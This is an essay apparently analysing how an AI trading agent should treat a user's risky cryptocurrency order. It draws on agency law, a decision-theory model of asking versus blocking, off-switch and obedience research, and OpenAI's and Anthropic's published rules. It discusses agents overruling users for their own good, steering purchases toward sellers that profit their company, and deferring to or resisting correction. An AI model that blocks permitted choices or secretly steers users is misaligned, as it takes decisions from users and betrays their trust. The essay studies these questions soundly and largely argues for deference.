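A broker who only received the $40,000 order could therefore place it, while one who had suggested it to a customer with no other savings would need a strong justification. With an AI agent, it may be unclear whether the agent suggested the order or only received it. Suppose the user asks on Monday whether small coins might beat index funds, gets an encouraging answer, and types her order on Tuesday. Taken alone, Tuesday's message is an instruction to an instrument, but she may be acting on Monday's advice.

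Being advised also means giving up some privacy. To judge whether the trade suits the user, an adviser needs information about her paid-off house, her pension and perhaps her plans to leave her job, while an instrument needs only the order. Someone who wants to gamble a small part of a large fortune may reasonably prefer not to explain her finances to software.

### Who appoints a guardian

A legal guardian gets his power over an adult's affairs from a court, which normally appoints him only after hearing evidence that the adult cannot manage them herself. The court can also remove him. An AI agent that refuses the cryptocurrency order for the user's own good takes a similar power over that decision without a hearing or supervision. A money manager also makes decisions for his client, but she hired him and can normally dismiss him.

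The best argument for guardians is what happened after Barclays had followed Mrs Philipp's instructions and she had lost £700,000. On 16 March the police told the bank that fraudsters had compromised her account, and the bank froze it. Three days later she tried to send the remaining £250,000 to the Emirates. When Barclays refused, she and her husband telephoned its fraud department and falsely claimed that they would lose a contract if the payment did not go out that day. The staff kept the block in place, which saved the £250,000, and about a week later the couple accepted that they had been deceived.

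But the bank was acting on information from a police investigation. An agent that objects to a cryptocurrency order usually has no comparable evidence, only its own view that the purchase is unwise. The Philipps' case supports stopping a payment when there is strong outside evidence of fraud, but not a general power to decide what a customer does with her money.

### Duties without anyone to bear them

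Desai and Riedl report that some legal commentators have called for applying the law of agency directly to AI agents, but they argue against it. Software cannot agree to act for a principal, as a human agent does. The law also relies on human agents wanting to avoid the penalties for breaking their duties, which can include lost pay, damages and even prosecution. These penalties cannot deter software, because it has no money to lose and no fear of prison.

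The duties therefore have to fall on the people and companies behind the software. In a Canadian case that Desai and Riedl discuss, a chatbot wrongly told an Air Canada customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, but the tribunal rejected the argument. So an adviser agent's duty to tell the user about the thinly traded coin has to become the developer's duty to build an agent that tells her. The developer's terms of service may promise much less, since such terms commonly disclaim perfect performance.

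Desai and Riedl propose using agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and using engineering to do both. An agent can buy things online only through the seller's systems, so some limits on its authority can be built into those systems, where the model's reasoning cannot override them. They also think software can be made to inform its principal more reliably than a human agent would, because it has little room to disobey.

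That is plausible for fixed rules. A broker's system can show the fee before every trade, regardless of what the model mentions. It is less plausible where the model has to judge what is worth mentioning. In the hot-tub test, for example, the DeepSeek model often noticed the danger but did not mention it. An instrument is therefore easier to build than an adviser. Robinhood can confine an agent to one account with a few lines of access control, but nobody knows how to write a rule that makes a model mention everything important and nothing else.

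### An adviser with access to the money

Someone might object that an adviser with access to the user's account always does more than advise. It selects the facts, frames the options and carries out the choice, so the user may feel that she decided even though the agent largely determined the result.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a simple version of the problem. A user wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within her limit, and she may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem, and say that a human agent who did the same would have broken his duty of loyalty.

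In this example the agent gives no advice. It steers the user by choosing between sellers, which an instrument can also do when an order leaves it the choice. Giving advice would offer it more ways to steer her. An agent whose company profits from cryptocurrency trades could mention the coin's recent gains and leave out how few people are buying it. If the company earns more from a savings product, the agent could dwell on the coin's risks until the user gives up on the purchase. That warning looks responsible and may even be accurate, but its purpose is not to inform her.

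Separating the roles would help. One agent could advise without being able to trade, while another traded without giving advice. Robinhood's design partly does this, since its customers' agents can read more accounts than they can trade in. The separation would be less useful if both agents came from the same company or ran on models with the same bias. It would also remove some of the convenience people use agents for. A simpler measure is to have the agent list the offers it rejected and any payment its company receives, which would reveal the $425 price but not a slanted choice of facts.

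### People who ask to be told what to do

So far the user has known what she wanted. Many people go to an AI system because they don't know, and some would like it to decide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the AI company that runs Claude.ai. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

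The researchers defined a conversation as disempowering if it leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not authentically her own, or with actions that do not fit her values. Since they could seldom tell someone's real values from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential was rare. The most common severe form, in which the AI might distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

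The researchers' category closest to the choice of roles is action distortion potential, where a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. They found at least moderate levels of it in 13,172 conversations. Users asked questions such as "what should I do", Claude replied with complete scripts or plans, and the users mostly accepted them. Personal relationships were the most common subject, but careers and money also came up often. In 0.018% of all conversations, about one in 5,500, there were signs that the user had acted against her own values. Typically she had sent someone, such as a partner or relative, a message Claude had drafted, and then regretted it because it didn't sound like her.

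Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, but the share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values. Users seem to like being told what to do until they regret the result. Training an agent on immediate approval might therefore teach it to take over its users' decisions.

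These numbers are not evidence that asking to be told what to do is a mistake. The rating scale counts a pattern of asking "what should I do" as moderate action distortion potential, so it partly measures delegation, whether or not harm follows. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not disempowering in itself, and that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also did not compare these users with similar people who decided alone, and who may also have regretted it. However, the count of regretted actions is probably too low, because it includes only users who expressed regret in the same conversation.

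An agent could make the problem worse. The people who regretted their messages had sent them personally, so they had a last chance to reread them and reconsider. An agent with access to the mailbox can remove that step. If the user accepts every recommendation, the agent can also become something like a guardian without overruling anyone. A good adviser would therefore sometimes answer "should I buy it?" by asking what the money is for. But if the user has already considered the matter and wants a recommendation, refusing to give one would be disrespectful.

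### Letting the user choose

Since people want different things from an agent, the user seems the right person to choose its role. If she asks for a guardian over her gambling account, she has consented to its refusals, so they don't meet one of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. If she asks for an instrument, she has already said that she doesn't want comments on her trades. She might also want different roles for different tasks, such as an instrument for groceries, an adviser for investments and a guardian for anything she buys after midnight. Each role also needs a scope of autonomy, meaning agreed limits on the agent's goals, spending, access and side effects, and on when it must stop and ask.

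The law already leaves much of this to agreement. The UK Supreme Court noted that a bank and its customer could agree by contract that the bank will not make a payment it reasonably believes the customer was tricked into ordering. Mrs Philipp, the customer in that case, lost because nobody claimed that her contract contained such a term. Agency also requires both sides' consent, and the principal can give new instructions or end the relationship.

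Many users will never choose a role for their agent, so developers have to pick a default. The adviser seems best for large or irreversible decisions. An unnecessary warning only gives the user an extra sentence to read, whereas an instrument's silence could let her lose her savings, and a guardian's mistake takes away a decision that was hers. For small purchases, even a sentence each time may be too much, and an instrument would do. The agent should be loyal to the user in every role. Even an instrument should not let her pay $450 for something on sale at $425, because in choosing it she agreed only to do without advice.

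A harder problem is that someone else may influence the user's choice of role. At the fraudster's direction, Dr Philipp falsely told a bank cashier that he had dealt before with the company receiving the money. A fraudster who could get him to say that could also have got him to switch an agent from guardian to instrument. One answer is to let a user add protection immediately but make her wait a day to remove it. Because the wait would sometimes frustrate a user who has changed her mind, it should apply only if she agreed to it when she first chose the role.

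## When asking pays and when blocking pays: a decision model

An agent in the adviser's role still has to decide which orders to interrupt. Few people want a question about every grocery order, but many would want one before moving $40,000 into a single cryptocurrency. A simple model from decision theory shows which factors determine whether an agent should ask, and why it needs much stronger grounds to block an order than to ask about it.

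The model uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the user would withdraw the order if she knew the relevant facts.
- q is the chance that a question reveals this, when it is true.
- L is the loss she avoids by withdrawing.
- c is what the interruption costs her, mostly in time and attention.
- V is the value of the order to a user who means it.

Only users who would change their minds count towards p, so it measures mistakes by the user's own standards. It is not the chance that the trade loses money, because a user may know that the coin is more likely to fall than to rise and still want it.

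Asking brings an expected benefit of p × q × L, so it pays when

p × q × L > c

For the cryptocurrency order, suppose that p = 0.05, q = 0.3, L = $10,000 and c = $2. (These numbers are illustrative. Two dollars is three minutes for someone who values her time at $40 an hour.) Of a thousand users who place this order, fifty would withdraw it if they knew more, and a question leads fifteen of those fifty to do so. Those fifteen save a total of $150,000, while answering the question takes $2,000 worth of time across all thousand users. Asking therefore saves an average of $150 per order and takes $2 worth of the user's time.

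Blocking the order would save all fifty, for a total of $500,000. But the other 950 meant what they said. If V is $2,000, they lose $1.9 million between them, and false alarms of this kind are a problem in scam detection too. Blocking beats simple obedience only when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × V, which rearranges to

p > V / (V + L)

Here the threshold is 2,000/12,000, or about 0.17, which is more than three times the assumed p.

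Even 0.17 is too low a threshold for blocking, because the agent could ask instead. At p = 0.2, blocking is worth $400 more than obeying, but asking is worth almost $600 more than obeying. Blocking becomes better than asking only when p reaches about 0.22. If the question were certain to reveal every mistake, that threshold would rise to 0.999. The case for blocking therefore depends mostly on the chance that a question will miss a mistake, so a developer considering a block should first try to write a better question.

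Asking can also do harm, because a question may deter people who meant their orders. With these numbers, asking costs more than it saves if it deters more than about 8% of them. Delay can also cost the user money. If the coin's price rises by half a per cent before she replies, she pays $200 more for the same purchase, which is more than the question was worth.

For small tasks, even asking is not worthwhile. If the user tells the agent to sort her downloads folder by file type, a small chance that she would prefer sorting by date does not justify asking her.

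| | Cryptocurrency order | Sorting a folder |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| q | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| L | $10,000 | $1 |
| c | $2 | $0.25 |
| V | $2,000 | $5 |
| Benefit of asking (p × q × L) | $150 | $0.01 |
| Does asking pay? | Yes | No |
| Blocking threshold, V / (V + L) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Does blocking pay? | No | No |

The question would cost her 25 times what it is worth, and asking separately about each of 300 files would cost her $75. If she also wanted the agent to delete duplicates permanently, and a mistake could destroy photographs worth $500 to her, one question would be worth $5, so the agent should ask it.

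### Horvitz's thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presents a version of this calculation. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz began with the choice between acting and doing nothing. The user may or may not want the service, so there are four possible outcomes, and the designer assigns each a utility. As the probability that she wants the service rises, acting becomes more attractive and doing nothing less so. The two are equally good at a threshold probability, p*, above which the program should act. If acting gains V when she wants the service and loses L when she doesn't, p* is L / (L + V). With the cryptocurrency numbers p* is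 0.83, so the agent should trade unless the chance that the user means the order is below that. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, which was for the chance that she doesn't mean it.

The option of asking splits this threshold in two. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants the service, since it wastes her time, and better than acting if she doesn't. It is therefore best at middle probabilities, where the agent is unsure. In the cryptocurrency example, that range is very wide. The agent should trade without asking if p is below about 1 in 1,500, ask if p is between that and 0.22, and refuse only if p is higher.

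These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that the threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user loses more from inaction. LookOut also let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut differs from a brokerage agent because it was guessing at a wish the user had not expressed, so doing nothing left her where she was. A user who types an order has said what she wants, and doing nothing now means refusing her. Her order is also strong evidence that she means it, so p should start low.

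### Estimating what a question is worth

A programmer could set p, q and L by hand for one kind of order, but an agent that handles many kinds of task has to estimate them as it works. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026), the language model makes these estimates itself. It lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each possibility. For each question it could ask, it predicts the likely answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. A question whose answer could not change the agent's choice has an expected improvement of zero, so the agent does not ask it.

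Dong and colleagues tested this approach on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One common alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below some level, which ignores the stakes. An agent that is 90% sure should probably go ahead if it is sorting files but ask if it is about to spend someone's savings.

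*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead measures a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, though the agent should also expect the answer to improve its use of tools. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that measures of information alone can favour questions irrelevant to the task. Asking the user why she likes this coin might reveal a lot about her without affecting whether she would still buy it.

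Their own method, REVOIR, also considers that the user may correct the agent after it acts. When corrections took little effort, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a mistake that the user can easily undo has a small L. In a test of ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. A mistake with the folder is easy to undo because she can sort it again, but by the time she objects to the cryptocurrency order, the price may have halved.

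Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents tended to ask fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they used the extra effort to compose an answer. Developers therefore can't assume that raising a model's reasoning effort will make it check with the user more often.

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at fixed points during the task. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 without the information, 0.78 if agents received it 10% of the way through, and 0.50 if they received it 30% of the way through. By 70%, the information no longer helped. Supplying missing details about which data to use helped until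 about halfway through.

Gulati and colleagues also let three frontier models, since superseded, ask questions at any point in a task. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. The two that asked typically did so around the middle of the task, too late for questions about the goal. In the cryptocurrency example, the agent should ask before it sells the index funds. A question after the sale could still prevent the coin purchase, but it couldn't undo the sale or any tax on it.

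Most of this evidence comes from simulated users who know exactly what they want and say so when asked. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) instead studied 48 people, 81% of whom preferred confirmations during a task to a single check at the end. But in all these studies the agent is trying to avoid its own misreadings and errors. When an agent second-guesses a clear order, p is the chance that the user is wrong, and she may not know it. The same arithmetic applies, but a method that is good at finding out which coin she meant may be much worse at finding out that she has misunderstood that coin.

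### Why uncertainty favours deference

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general reason for an agent to leave the decision to its user. It models whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it has only partial information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to stop it.

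The cryptocurrency example fits this game. Suppose the trade is worth $2,000 to the user with probability 0.95 and costs her $10,000 with probability 0.05. If the agent trades without asking, the expected value is $1,900 − $500, or $1,400. If it does nothing, the value is zero. If it lets her decide and she knows which case she is in, she approves the good trade and stops the bad one, so the expected value is $1,900. Deferring is therefore worth $500 more than trading without asking, which is the agent's best option alone.

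If the chance of a mistake rises to 0.3, trading would lose an average of $1,600, so an agent relying on its own estimate should refuse. But refusing is worth nothing, while letting a user who knows her own case decide is still worth $1,400. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the user chooses rationally, deferring to her is never worse than acting or shutting down, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad for her. An agent that is already certain gains nothing by deferring, because it can't learn anything from her decision.

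The result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also consider a person who makes random errors, mostly when little is at stake. Deferring to her is worthwhile if the robot is unsure enough about what is good for her and her choices follow her interests closely enough. If the robot is confident about what is good for her and expects her to choose erratically, it does better by its own calculation to ignore her.

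This depends heavily on the agent's confidence. An agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and of little use if it is underconfident, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want designers to represent its real uncertainty accurately. An agent's confidence that the user is wrong is therefore a poor reason to overrule her unless someone has checked how often such confidence is justified.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two reasons why an uncertain agent might still not defer. The agent may not value learning, and even if it does, it may not be certain that it will learn what the human actually prefers. The second reason applies when a user approves prompts without reading them, because her click is weak evidence of whether she wants the trade.

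Each side usually knows something the other doesn't, which complicates the decision further. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a rational AI always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less informed one. If an agent tells the cryptocurrency buyer what the coin's code does before asking for her decision, she becomes the better-informed party, which strengthens the argument for deferring to her. But according to the same paper, simple attempts to encourage deference under partial information can backfire.

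### When disobedience would help

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the cryptocurrency case than the off-switch game is, because it starts from the human's order instead of the robot's plan. In its model, a human repeatedly gives orders that reflect her preferences imperfectly. The robot infers her preferences from these orders, and may then follow an order or do what it thinks she would like better.

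They proved that if the human sometimes makes mistakes, the best possible robot does better for her than one that always obeys. A robot that always obeys repeats all her mistakes, while one that has learned her preferences can correct some of them. For example, a user who always buys the cheapest fund of a given kind, and one day picks an expensive one with a similar name, has probably made a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

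The proof assumes that the robot considers everything she might care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which her preferences depended on features of each action that the robot did not track. That robot could leave her worse off than one that always obeyed, and it disobeyed too often. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and its disobedience still benefited her somewhat.

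This is probably the most important result for brokerage agents, because their models of users leave out a great deal. An agent may track returns, fees and volatility but be unable to represent a user's wish for a small chance of leaving her job next year. Her order then looks like a mistake, and the more the agent trusts its model, the more firmly it will "correct" her. More data about her past trades won't necessarily help if those trades don't reflect her reason for this one.

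Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Their robot obeys its user for a trial period while checking whether its model of her preferences can explain her orders. If the model often fails to explain even a first order, the robot concludes that the model is missing something and goes on obeying. They also favour an inference method under which the robot follows her first order if any set of preferences in the model would make it the best choice. An order for a volatile coin passes this test easily, but very few people would have preferences that make a coin nobody can ever resell the best choice.

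"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually learn when to disobey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. Its simulations used artificial preferences and a simple pattern of human error, so developers can't use them to estimate how often a real agent would be wrong. They do show that evidence of human error is not enough to justify disobedience, because the agent's model of the human may contain worse errors.

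### A cautious agent and a user who likes risk

An agent can easily misjudge a user's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are choosing a restaurant. Both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B, and both know they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B. They differ only in how much risk they will accept.

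In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the value of a bet is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. A coin toss that wins 10 units of utility or loses 1 is therefore as good as one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, since both are worth 4.5 on average. Almost everyone would see a difference between these bets. Clatterbuck and colleagues report robust evidence that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations, though some will accept a high risk of failure for a large enough prize.

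An agent that is more cautious than its user will tend to read her gamble as an error. Suppose it assumes she shares its caution and therefore puts p at 0.5 when the true figure is 0.05. It then calculates that blocking her order is worth $4,000, when blocking actually costs users like her an average of $1,400. The agent may be right about the prices and the odds of the gamble and still overrule her because its attitude to risk differs from hers. An agent that is bolder than its user will stay silent when she would have wanted a warning.

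Both formulas have this weakness because they average gains and losses in dollars. If the user dreads losing her savings more than the dollar figure reflects, L should be larger, and if she values the small chance of a fortune for its own sake, V should be larger.

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that AI agents acting as proxies should copy their users' risk attitudes, while developers should set or tightly limit the attitudes of off-the-shelf tools. An agent that trades a user's money on her instructions seems closer to a proxy. But copying her attitude is difficult, because people's answers about hypothetical gambles don't predict what they do. Her answers to a sign-up questionnaire are therefore weak evidence that she would be unhappy with today's order, and the agent would do better to mention the worst case and let her answer.

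### Can autonomy have a price?

A follower of Feinberg would object to using V at all. If a competent adult's authority over her own money is a right, a favourable calculation does not entitle anyone to overrule her. Under the blocking formula, if mistaken users stood to lose $1 million instead of $10,000 and V stayed at $2,000, blocking would be worthwhile once p exceeded 0.2%. At that threshold, the agent would stop almost five hundred people who meant their orders for each person it saved from a mistake.

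One reply is that V is too low because it leaves out the wrong of being overruled. Valuing that wrong at $20,000 would raise the threshold in the original example from 0.17 to 0.69. Arneson could accept this, but Feinberg could not, because a large enough L would still outweigh any finite value. An infinite value would rule out blocking altogether and make the formula unnecessary.

A better reply is to treat the right as a limit on what the agent may do, and to use the arithmetic only within that limit. The agent then may not block an informed and voluntary order, whatever p and L are. But the user still makes the decision when the agent asks about a folder or a $40,000 trade, so the right to decide doesn't settle whether the agent should ask. The formula for asking still applies. Dropping the formula for blocking matters less than one might expect, because a good question usually works better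 than blocking.

Even with this limit, an agent must judge uncertain cases, because Feinberg's right protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and the agent can't be sure which ones are. If it stops orders when it doubts that the user understands them, it will sometimes stop a user who does. A defender of the right therefore also needs a threshold for stopping orders, but can set it far higher than V / (V + L) and insist that the agent let the order proceed as soon as the doubt is resolved.

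The user can also set V herself, as LookOut's users could, just as she can choose her agent's role. If she doesn't, the developer has to guess V, and the results on missing features are a good reason to assume that it is higher than it looks.

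## What developers' published rules say about the user's right to decide

When a user has not said how much she would mind being overruled, her agent behaves as its developer trained it to. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the models behind many agents, have each published a long description of how they want their models to behave. Both companies let the user decide on most lawful choices that put only herself at risk, such as the $40,000 cryptocurrency order. They give different reasons for this, and Anthropic leaves its models more room to make exceptions.

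OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of rules with worked examples of good and bad replies. The October 2025 edition contains the clauses that matter most for the order. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what the model can do. The summaries mention no change to the clauses on scope, side effects or the user's decisions, but both revisions also included small edits that OpenAI does not list.

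### Who can give the agent orders

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can change them during a conversation. Instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by those from the developer who built the product, and then those from the user. Guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override, rank lowest. OpenAI puts as many of its rules as it can in this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

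The user therefore ranks below the developer. If a broker built a trading agent on an OpenAI model and told it to refuse all orders for small coins, the agent should refuse her order, however well she understood the coin. OpenAI accepts this because it expects that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. As with Mill's buyers, who can go elsewhere, competition protects her only if she knows about the restriction.

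OpenAI tells its models to keep developers' instructions private by default, but not to mislead users by applying them quietly, unless the developer has explicitly marked them as confidential. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. A trading agent that refuses an order under a broker's rule should likewise say that it can't place the order, so the user knows to look for another way to place it.

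A broker that only supplies a connector has less power over the model, though it can still reject a trade. Whatever its server sends back is tool output, which has no authority by default, so the agent should treat a message urging caution as information, not as an instruction.

### Pushing back, then obeying

OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee. It may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, as far as it can reasonably infer them, while respecting her final decision. Respecting a decision doesn't by itself require helping to carry it out, but another clause mostly does require that help, because it bars the model from refusing a request unless the ranking of instructions requires refusal.

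Refusing the cryptocurrency order would therefore need support from another rule, and the obvious candidates don't apply. The trade is legal. OpenAI wants its models to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, but its examples are physical dangers such as a gas leak, unstable scaffolding and a smoking pan. Even then, it wants the model to speak up without being judgemental. When a user reports a stranger loitering outside her home at night, the model should tell her to call the emergency services but should not contact the police for her.

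The agent and the user must also share an understanding of the agent's scope of autonomy. The agent must stay within this scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest, and must ask for a wider scope if one would help. In OpenAI's example, a user requests a business trip to London. The agent replies with a list of what it plans to book, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for her to agree. Every scope needs such a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope.

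This clause mainly guards against agents that do too much. An agent that sold the index funds and moved the money into a savings account the user had never mentioned would clearly break it. One that bought $4,000 of the coin instead of $40,000 would stay within her spending limit but still fail to follow her instruction. OpenAI also forbids a model from pursuing goals that its instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

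The model also may not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. An agent that considered speculation immoral could not block the trade for that reason, or tell the user's husband about it. The same clause forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other companies that provide language models.

But a broker may give its own agent commercial instructions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop called Acme tells its agent not to mention other shops' products, and the model is right to obey. Customers can still decide for themselves, but they may not hear about a better offer, so the rules don't fully solve the loyalty problem that Riedl and Desai described.

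### When the agent should pause

OpenAI wants the model to tell the user before it takes actions that are logically necessary to carry out a request, but the model doesn't have to wait for approval. It should ask before taking actions that the request does not clearly imply. The cryptocurrency order specifies what to sell, how much, and what to buy, so both trades are necessary and the agent could announce them and go ahead. The agent should ask about an unexpected fee, because the order does not clearly imply that she would pay it.

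However, OpenAI also wants the model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and lists spending money as a side effect. Its example is a user who asks the agent to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete old promotional emails. Although the request requires deleting emails, the agent in OpenAI's preferred response asks first and suggests archiving them instead. An agent that starts deleting without asking has broken the rule.

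The examples are consistent if what matters is how much the user has left the agent to decide. In the email request, she has not said exactly which emails count, so the agent might delete something she wanted, whereas the cryptocurrency order leaves almost nothing open. On this reading, the agent should pause over vague requests and carry out exact ones. But a $40,000 trade is much more serious than the loss of a few promotional emails. The clause on side effects is a root rule, while the clause allowing necessary actions is only a guideline, so it would be reasonable for the agent to pause before the trade as well. Under the decision model, a single question is easily worth asking unless the user has said she doesn't want to be interrupted.

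The case for asking is clearer when the order conflicts with something else she has said. OpenAI wants the model to check with the user before a potentially costly action if the instruction seems to conflict with what she otherwise intends, or if she may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not". If she wrote last week that her savings must stay in index funds until she retires, the agent should ask whether she has changed her mind before acting.

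OpenAI gives an example of a user asking whether to buy a single company's stock, though none of a user ordering a risky investment. The model should explain that it can't give direct financial advice, add that broad index funds serve most people's goals better, and offer to set out the case for and against the stock. A reply with only disclaimers counts as a failure. So OpenAI lets a model volunteer the kind of general presumption Mill distrusted, as long as the user remains free to ignore it. OpenAI is more reticent about personal decisions. If someone asks whether to leave her boyfriend, the model should help her think about it but not answer for her.

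### The flight to Iceland

In one example, OpenAI wants the model to withhold help with a lawful choice for the user's own good. A user writes that he feels incredible after two nights without sleep and is getting closer to universal truths. He asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow so he can see the Northern Lights. In the model answer, the agent expresses concern that he may be deciding impulsively, suggests that he rest and talk to a professional or someone he trusts, and lists no flights. Listing them would break a root rule against encouraging mania, and neither he nor a developer can override that rule.

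There is good reason for caution because he shows recognisable signs of mania, and a manic person may spend money in ways he later regrets. Stopping him only to find out whether he is competent to decide would be soft paternalism, but the agent does not try to find out, even by asking him a question. OpenAI also does not explain what the agent should do if he says that he has just worked two night shifts and has wanted to see the Northern Lights for years. Refusing despite good evidence that he was well would be hard paternalism.

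The agent also intervenes very early, since looking up fares spends no money and doesn't commit him to anything. By analogy, if a user says that two sleepless nights of watching the coin have revealed the secret of the markets to her, an agent should probably not carry out her $40,000 order to sell the index funds. Her wording would matter more than the size of the order, because the same order given in one plain sentence would not give the agent that reason to stop.

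### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It treats respect for autonomy as part of being helpful, including the user's right to make decisions about her own life. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude may voice its concern but should then try to fix the bug her way. OpenAI gives similar guidance when it compares its assistant to a conscientious employee.

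Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing and not only their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. In its example, a user says her boss will fire her if the code doesn't work, and Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to mention it. But Anthropic counts needless caveats and unrequested lectures as failures, so an agent that placed the cryptocurrency order and then added five paragraphs on diversification would not be showing the kind of care Anthropic wants.

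The passage most relevant to the order is in the part on avoiding harm. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude has to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and Anthropic thinks Claude should generally err on the side of autonomy. The reasoning applies at least as well to money, although the word "dangerous" suggests climbing without ropes more than buying a volatile coin. The word "generally" matters more, because it allows exceptions without specifying them. A Claude agent might reasonably make one for a retired user about to risk everything she has.

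Anthropic is more specific about how Claude should decline. Claude must be open about declining and must not present a deliberately weakened result as complete. It may offer to do part of a task or suggest a safer way to the same goal, but it should not do something other than what the user asked for unless the user wants that. By default, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can get help elsewhere. This applies whatever the business deploying Claude has told it.

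During long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid losing time to waiting where it can, for instance by asking the user a question and continuing with other work in the meantime. But it says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay right before a potentially destructive action. This fits the brokerage case well, because the agent can compare exchanges while it waits but should not sell the funds.

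### The order under both documents

The table applies the two documents to a user who shows no sign of confusion, illness or fraud. Neither company discusses this order, so the entries are inferences from the clauses above.

| Response | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Allowed if the agent knows nothing that would materially change her view | Allowed, though Claude should usually volunteer facts she would want |
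| Comply and comment | Allowed, but a comment after the trade comes too late to inform it | The same |
| Warn, then comply | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ask for confirmation | Unclear, because the order is exact but the trade is hard to undo | Probably right before a large trade |
| Delay until the next day | No clause supports it once she has confirmed | Hard to justify, but possible in an exceptional case |
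| Refuse | Not because of financial risk alone | Possible, but against the general presumption |
| Buy $4,000 instead | Not without her agreement | Not without her agreement |
| Buy $4,000 secretly | No | No |

The two companies agree most firmly on the last two rows of the table. A developer could therefore forbid substitution outright without settling the harder questions about warnings and refusals.

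The coin that can never be resold is an easier case under both documents. OpenAI's default honesty rule prohibits deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, which surely includes a resale ban. An agent that had read the coin's code would have to tell her about the ban, but if she still wanted the coin, the agent would have no clear ground under OpenAI's clauses to refuse.

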